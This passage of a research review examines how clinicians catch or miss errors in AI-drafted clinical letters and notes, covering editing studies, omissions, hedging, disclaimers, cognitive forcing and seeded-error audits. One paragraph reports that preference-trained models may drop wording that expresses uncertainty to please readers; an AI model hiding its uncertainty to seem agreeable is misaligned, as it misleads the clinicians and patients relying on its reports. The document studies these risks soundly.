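Precision = share of the draft's content that also appears in the clinician's reply

Recall = share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains

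Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the large commercial models the researchers tested, had a precision of 20% and a recall of 43%. Turning its draft into the clinician's actual reply would require deleting four-fifths of the draft and writing more than half of the reply. The researchers combine precision and recall into a score of 0.26, which they interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

The clinicians also differed from each other. When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the score was 0.24. Much of the editing of the AI drafts would therefore come from differences in what clinicians like to say, not from faults in the drafts.

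Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* warns that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than writing replies themselves. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure it, because nobody in the study edited a draft. Nor was the hospital network using the models to answer patients. The method assumes that clinicians edit a draft until it says what they would have said themselves. That assumption failed in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, where up to 45% of physicians sent a faulty draft unedited. A draft that would need heavy editing by the Dartmouth measure may therefore get almost none.

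In the Dartmouth comparison, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while the smaller models did so in only 2% when the researchers gave them no special guidance. Those models gave a medical assessment in 89% of their drafts, compared with 34% of the clinicians' replies. In one case, a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

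The draft about the child with ketoacidosis had the same error. Both drafts explained a symptom when the clinician first needed more information. Nothing in a reply shows that a question was left out, so a reader can find the reply sensible without knowing what is missing.

### When editing makes a draft worse

Doctors can also edit a draft without improving it. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025), Song, Park and colleagues had six emergency physicians in Seoul write discharge notes for 50 past patients. After an hour's break, the physicians edited AI drafts for the same patients. Three other doctors then rated the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been written.

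| Average rating | Written by hand | AI draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edited notes were better than handwritten ones in every respect, but slightly less complete and less correct than the drafts before editing. The physicians seem to have shortened the drafts and lost some content. The drop in correctness is harder to explain. The physicians may have introduced mistakes, but the raters agreed only weakly about correctness.

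The differences are also tiny and may not be real. Each rater saw the same draft six times, once for each physician, and may have come to recognise it. When the researchers counted only the first rating of each case, the edited notes were still more concise than the drafts, but the other differences were no longer significant.

These physicians edited the drafts, but the drafts still shaped what they wrote. On a scale of overlapping wording from 0 to 1, the edited notes scored 0.83 against the AI's draft and 0.69 against the physician's own earlier note. The raters preferred the drafts to the physicians' own notes on everything except conciseness, so a physician who deferred to the draft usually ended up with a better note, and it would be wrong to call this overreliance.

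One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed them, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. That rate is close to the 82% of unsupported additions that the paediatric doctors removed, but it comes from a single error. The physicians had also read each patient's record earlier the same day. They spent a median of 32 seconds on each note, which would have left little time to check whether anyone had applied a splint if the patient had been unfamiliar.

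*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) describes a small trial in Kyoto in which 17 eye doctors produced discharge summaries and referrals for six invented patients. Eight edited AI drafts and nine wrote from scratch. Specialists who didn't know how each document was written generally rated the edited drafts highest and the unedited AI drafts lowest.

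The most likely reason for the different results is the quality of the drafts. Song and colleagues trained their model on 592 cases from the same hospital, and its drafts were better than what the physicians wrote. Takayama and colleagues used a small general-purpose model to fill in templates, which left the doctors more to correct. If this is right, doctors add most when a draft is visibly poor. Neither study shows how well doctors find the few errors in a good draft. A Korean digital health company helped fund Song's study, and the developers of the Kyoto software took part in Takayama's.

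### Noticing what isn't there

Most audits of AI notes find more omissions than any other kind of error. Fox and colleagues list earlier studies in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors that human reviewers found. In their own audit the share was 23%, largely because the AI reviewers they used to confirm errors accepted 24.6% of suspected invented statements but only 6.1% of suspected omissions.

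A reviewer can check whether a note contains an invented fact by searching the transcript. If the note mentions nifedipine and nobody in the conversation did, the note is wrong. The reviewer can confirm an omission only by judging whether the missing fact belonged in the note, and two good doctors may disagree about that. The AI reviewers rejected most suspected omissions because the fact didn't seem important or because a note of that kind didn't need it. In a sample of 40 rejections, ten were made because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, where the next reader might miss it.

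*For the record* gives a simpler reason why omissions are difficult to catch. The reviewer has to recognise that something is missing instead of correcting a false statement. In Mrs Hale's letter, the words "three times a day" give the doctor a reason to check the gabapentin, but nothing would remind them of ibuprofen.

Language models also have difficulty detecting omissions. In a companion study, Fox and colleagues tested how well models could tell faulty notes from clean ones, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when a note contained added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when something was missing. Fatigue and time pressure can't explain the models' low scores on omissions, so much of the difficulty must lie in the task.

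Doctors also leave things out of their own notes. Song and colleagues found six AI drafts with an omission and compared them with the six physicians' handwritten notes on the same patients. In 21 of the 36 handwritten notes (58%), the physician had omitted the same item. Either the items weren't important, as the researchers conclude, or the physicians and the model both omitted important ones. Either way, it would be unfair to count all six omissions against the drafts. The researchers checked whether physicians removed the invented splint but not whether they added the missing items, which would have been more informative.

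Physicians can find omissions when they look for them. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported an accidental omission in 18%. Fox and colleagues used a very different method and found accidental omissions in 15.4% of notes. But the physicians in the first study were filling in an evaluation that asked them to think about what was missing, and a doctor signing a letter at the end of a shift has no such reminder.

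Researchers have not shown that clinicians miss omissions more often than false statements in ordinary draft review. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, two of the four errors were failures to mention an emergency, and physicians missed them about as often as the other two, a misspelled drug and outdated advice. With only two errors of each kind, the study could easily have failed to detect a difference.

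### Is fluent writing to blame?

None of these studies varied how well the drafts were written. Biro and colleagues gave every physician the same polished replies, and the paediatric trial compared AI drafts with templates, not with clumsier drafts containing the same mistakes. A physician who sends advice about a stomach virus to the parent of a child with ketoacidosis may have been persuaded by the smooth wording, but may also have trusted the system because its other replies were good, been in a hurry, or failed to think of diabetes.

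The most suggestive comparison is with older speech-recognition software, which typed what a doctor dictated. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a far better result than in either study that counted surviving errors in AI drafts. Speech-recognition software often types the wrong word, which may leave a sentence that makes no sense, whereas a language model's mistakes usually do make sense. If reviewers catch errors mainly when a sentence reads strangely, that would explain why they seem to do well with dictated notes and badly with AI drafts.

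That comparison has obvious weaknesses. Different people checked different notes for different errors, and a doctor who has dictated a note knows what it should say. The comparison also concerns how plausible an error is rather than how fluent the surrounding prose is. "Gabapentin 300 mg three times a day" would be just as plausible in a hastily typed drug list, and a doctor might miss it there too.

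An experiment using Biro and colleagues' case of the sick child could separate these explanations. One group of physicians would see the parent's message with the drafted reply, a second would see the message with only the words "probable stomach virus", and a third would see the message alone. If the first two groups missed the ketoacidosis equally often, and more often than the third, the wrong suggestion would account for the additional misses and the prose would have no added effect.

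## What lowers reliance on wrong prose, and do the remedies for alert fatigue help?

Clinicians have learned to dismiss warnings, and hospitals have four main remedies for this alert fatigue: showing fewer alerts, ranking them by severity, targeting them more precisely, and requiring a reason for each override. A doctor reading Mrs Hale's letter has a different problem, because nothing warns them about the gabapentin dose. Some of the remedies also help with prose, but the most obvious one mostly doesn't.

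### Fewer, ranked and better-aimed alerts

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee ran a programme called Clickbusters, in which staff put alerts through a ten-step review with the clinicians concerned. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the programme reduced unnecessary alerts by 15%. That figure doesn't show whether clinicians responded better to the alerts that remained. They may have, since Alruwaili and colleagues describe a study of British primary care in which override rates were higher where there were more alerts.

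The equivalent for prose would be a shorter draft. If Mrs Hale's letter made six claims instead of twelve, her doctor would have fewer to check and might check them better. But the letter has to include the gabapentin dose, and every cut risks leaving out something else important, as happened with the ibuprofen. Hospitals can remove alerts fairly freely because most are useless, whereas most statements in a letter are true and needed.

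Ranking alerts by severity lets the software interrupt only for the most dangerous problems. The chart review that Ancker and colleagues describe supports ranking, because clinicians overrode alerts inappropriately more often when more noncritical alerts arrived at the same time. Ranking won't help much if clinicians dismiss the top alerts too, as those in Alabama did.

This remedy carries over to prose better than the others. A hospital knows which kinds of statement do the most harm when they are wrong, even though it doesn't know which statement in a letter is wrong. It can ask reviewers to compare every dose, allergy and follow-up test with the record, and to read the rest normally. Mrs Hale's doctor would then have caught the gabapentin error, and probably the missing blood test.

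Better targeting means using more of the hospital's information about a patient to decide whether to show an alert. Alruwaili and colleagues cite a study at several American hospitals in which clinicians made fewer inappropriate overrides when kidney alerts took account of the patient's circumstances. To target warnings at sentences in a draft, software would need to estimate which sentences are doubtful. Language models can do this to some extent, and researchers have tried several ways of showing the estimates to readers.

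The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts are useful mainly to the people who maintain the alerts. Clinicians at Vanderbilt left 85,886 comments on alerts in a year. Liu and colleagues describe an alert elsewhere that advised insulin for emergency patients, which clinicians kept overriding with comments such as "patient is already on insulin". A logical error had made the software miss some earlier doses. In another study they cite, researchers used such comments to find malfunctions in 26% of alert rules. But people also type anything that will close the box, and Liu and colleagues had to discard entries such as "n/a" and "ok" before analysing the Vanderbilt comments.

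Reviewers of drafts could likewise record why they made an important correction. If several doctors wrote "dose not adjusted for kidneys", someone could fix the fault for everyone. If reviewers had to give a reason for accepting a draft, many would probably just write "ok". They can also only record the errors they notice.

### Letting doubt show in the wording

One way to mark a doubtful statement is to word it as uncertain. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 Americans, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look up anything. Most also saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong.

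In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a personal hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A third group saw answers without hedges, and a fourth had no AI. Because there were only two possible answers, the published accuracy figures also show what share of people ended up agreeing with the AI.

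| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (reached the same answer independently) | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| AI, no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| Personal hedges: answers without one | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| Personal hedges: answers with one | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal hedges: answers without one | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal hedges: answers with one | 83.1% | 52.0% |

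Both kinds of hedge lowered agreement with right answers as well as wrong ones. Personal hedges lowered agreement by about 8 points on wrong answers and 3 on right ones, while impersonal hedges lowered it by 15 points on wrong answers and nearly 12 on right ones. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis. In the planned analysis, overall accuracy rose from 63.9% without hedges to 72.8% with personal hedges, while the rise with impersonal hedges could have been due to chance.

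The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. Yet hedges reduced agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones. The most likely explanation is that they prompted people to check. In the group with personal hedges, participants reported searching the internet for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. Looking an answer up usually shows whether it is right. This explanation also fits the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that people who knew an answer was doubtful, but had nothing to check it against, did no better on the questions.

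There was no sign that hedging some answers made the unhedged wrong ones seem safer, although silence from an alert system can have a similar effect. People who saw hedges agreed with unhedged wrong answers no more often than the group that never saw a hedge, and less often if the hedges were personal.

In a clinical draft, though, hedges would have the same base-rate problem as alerts. Suppose one statement in 120 is wrong, the invented rate used earlier, and a model hedges 80% of its wrong statements and 10% of its right ones. In 30 notes with 1,200 statements in total, it hedges 8 of the 10 wrong ones and 119 of the 1,190 right ones, so only 8 of the 127 hedges (6.3%) mark an error. A doctor who checks all 127 finds most of the errors with about a tenth of the work of checking every statement. But nearly all of those checks, about four per note, find nothing, and a doctor who has learned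 to ignore alerts could learn to ignore hedges too.

Readers may not want hedges either. Participants who saw personal hedges rated their willingness to use the system at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that the people whose preferences developers use to train models are biased against text that expresses uncertainty. A company that trains its model to please readers may therefore remove the wording that would have made them check the model's answers.

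### Disclaimers, highlights and hints

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three other remedies in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two hard reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Half of the advice was wrong. Some people saw the advice unchanged. For others, the researchers added a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information", highlighted the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, or removed the final answer so that people had to work it out from the argument.

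The table covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. It includes people whose first answer was also wrong, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the relative self-reliance figures in other studies.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice unchanged | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
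| Final answer removed | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and removing the answer clearly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. People also followed right advice less often, although those declines could be due to chance. They seem to have become warier of the AI in general rather than better at spotting its mistakes.

The disclaimer was the only remedy that significantly improved the ratio between the two rates. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) treats this experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, but the disclaimer did seem to change behaviour on these questions. The better reason to doubt the disclaimer is that the evidence for its effect rests on two questions and a p-value of 0.04 among many comparisons, and the effect did not recur when the same people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans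 in a jar.

A disclaimer also appears on every answer, so a doctor who reads forty drafts a week sees the same warning forty times, mostly on sound drafts. Bo and colleagues expect people to get used to the disclaimer, as they do to alarms, but their participants saw it for about ten minutes.

Highlighting is more specific, but it may mark the wrong words. The researchers coloured a word red if the model had given it a probability below about 37%, and pink if below about 61%. A word can get a low probability because the model could have phrased the sentence another way. In Mrs Hale's letter, "cautiously" might turn red because "carefully" would have done as well. "Three times a day" might stay black, because that is how doctors usually prescribe gabapentin.

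### Deciding before reading

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but for a quarter of the meals it chose the wrong ingredient to replace. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide for themselves first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The analysis covered 199 people.

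| When the AI was wrong | Chose the right ingredient | Chose the AI's wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | not applicable |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% |

Forcing people to think recovered a little under half of the accuracy they had lost to wrong suggestions. But accuracy across all the meals was about the same, at 57% with forcing and 56% without. For the three-quarters of meals where the AI was right, these figures imply that people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw the suggestion at once, and about 67% of the time with forcing. This rough calculation suggests that forcing people to think also made them reject some good advice.

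The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. People who decide first can still follow wrong advice. Bo and colleagues' participants all answered before seeing the advice, yet they followed 56% of the unchanged wrong advice that contradicted their answers. The dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first, and they gave up about a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong.

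Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the idea by giving 214 people AI drafts for writing tasks, along with the AI's plan for each. Before deciding whether a draft was ready, some people answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the work feel more demanding. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so asking clinicians which safeguard they prefer may be a poor way to choose one.

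A doctor who decided everything before reading the draft would in effect be writing the letter. But Mrs Hale's doctor could note three things before opening the draft: gabapentin once a day, ibuprofen stopped, blood test within a week. Comparing the draft with that list would reveal the wrong dose and both omissions. None of these experiments tested such a list, so its benefit for omissions is an inference. The list would also work less well for a doctor who didn't know the patient.

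### Giving the reviewer something to compare

Deciding first helps only if the reviewer can tell which version is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check independently. This is a reason to make checking easier as well as to tell people to do more of it.

Visible disagreement can help too. In the experiment with the AI called Theta, Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. Text shown with heat maps and arguments on both sides of an answer showed similar promise in earlier experiments, perhaps because it also gave readers something to compare. If the record lists two different gabapentin doses, a draft that gives both and marks the conflict is safer than one that smoothly states only one of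 them.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found a similar pattern in language models. They asked models to find security flaws in code and gave them notes from an analysis tool, some of which were false. When a note falsely stated that a safety check was present, the share of real flaws that some models found fell by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it. Telling models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Verifying each note separately, then showing the models which ones were false, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points in cases where a note had falsely stated that a check was present. A second model had a smaller gain, which could be due to chance.

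These results come from models reading code, not doctors reading letters, so the comparison is only suggestive. But an alert, like a false alarm, gives the reader something to look for, while a sentence in a letter is more like an assurance that no check is needed. If a hospital uses a second model to check its drafts, that model may need to compare each statement with the record before it sees the draft's reassuring explanation.

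### Why not make the text harder to read?

If easy reading makes people less critical, an obvious remedy is to make text harder to read. *Overcoming Intuition* (Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2007) seemed to show that this works. In the study, 40 Princeton students answered three puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Of the students who read the puzzles in clear print, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in faint, small print.

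Later researchers could not reproduce the effect. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that hard-to-read print did not change how many puzzles people solved. They looked for groups or settings in which it helped and found none. People took slightly longer to answer, but there was little evidence that they reasoned more carefully.

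The experiments with coloured letters suggest that text that is harder to read might make doctors doubt right doses as well as wrong ones. It could also make them misread a dose.

Text can also be easy to see but hard to use. In the jar task, Bo and colleagues gave some people the steps of the AI's calculation without the final number. These people moved towards unhelpful advice in 57% of cases, compared with 85% for people who saw the number, but they also moved towards helpful advice less often (67% compared with 91%). They took nearly twice as long over the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate. The extra effort made people less likely to use the advice but didn't help them judge it.

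### What the trial of trained physicians can show

Many hospitals hope that training will teach clinicians to use AI critically. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half got the recommendations unchanged, and the other half got a version in which the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six.

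| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The errors probably had a larger effect than these averages show. If the groups did equally well on the three cases where both received sound advice, the whole difference came from the other three, where physicians given flawed advice would have scored about 28 points lower. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

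The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by bad advice after a 20-hour course. It can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. No group worked without ChatGPT, so some of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice. For example, a physician who ignored a wrong recommendation and then failed to diagnose the case alone would still lower the score.

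A separate trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also recruited only physicians with such training. Measuring the effect of training would require both trained and untrained physicians, with some in each group receiving sound advice and others flawed advice. If the course worked, flawed advice would do less damage among the trained physicians, and they would still make good use of sound advice. A course that simply made physicians suspicious might reduce the damage from flawed advice but also lead them to make less use of sound advice.

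### Counting what reviewers miss

AHRQ, the US agency for health-care quality research, points out that the case for human review of AI text assumes reviewers are effective and consistent, which is not always true. Hospitals can test this assumption, but they can't use edit rates, the easiest measure to collect, because edit rates count only what reviewers changed.

Seeded errors also show what reviewers overlooked. The catch rate is the share of seeded errors that reviewers correct. It also allows an estimate of how many genuine errors remain:

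Genuine errors left ≈ genuine errors corrected × (1 − catch rate) ÷ catch rate

Suppose reviewers correct 60% of the seeded errors and 30 genuine errors in the same notes. This implies that the drafts contained about 50 genuine errors, of which about 20 remain.

This works only if the seeded errors are as hard to find as the genuine ones. Thirty corrections would imply about 7 missed errors at the paediatric trial's 82% catch rate for unsupported additions, but about 81 at the 27% rate for wrongly expanded abbreviations. A hospital therefore needs a separate catch rate for each important kind of error, including omissions.

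Seeded errors also need to be fairly rare, or reviewers will become more alert than usual, so a precise estimate of the catch rate takes a long time. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 39% to 78%. If they catch 60 of 100, it is about 50% to 69%, but at one seeded error in every 30 notes, a hospital would need 3,000 notes to place 100. Someone must also remove any errors the reviewers missed before the notes reach a patient's record, or run the test on copies of old cases.

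Comparing signed documents with the record doesn't require planting errors. A second clinician would check Mrs Hale's letter, for example, against the prescription chart and the ward's plan. This method counts the errors that reached the family doctor, but it takes time, and the record can be wrong too. The clinicians also have to agree beforehand on what counts as an error, as the audit of AI scribe notes showed.

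Computer logs can add some detail about how people review AI-written text. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) found that people who relied less on a chatbot read and understood its response before acting, while those who overrelied kept switching between the chatbot and their task. The groups were small, with 17 and 7 people. In a hospital, a log could show whether a doctor opened the prescription chart, but not whether they noticed the dose.

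A fair test also has to count the correct statements that reviewers make wrong. A doctor who deletes every doubtful sentence would remove most seeded errors but could still send a worse letter. The test also needs a comparison group of clinicians who write the same letters without a draft.
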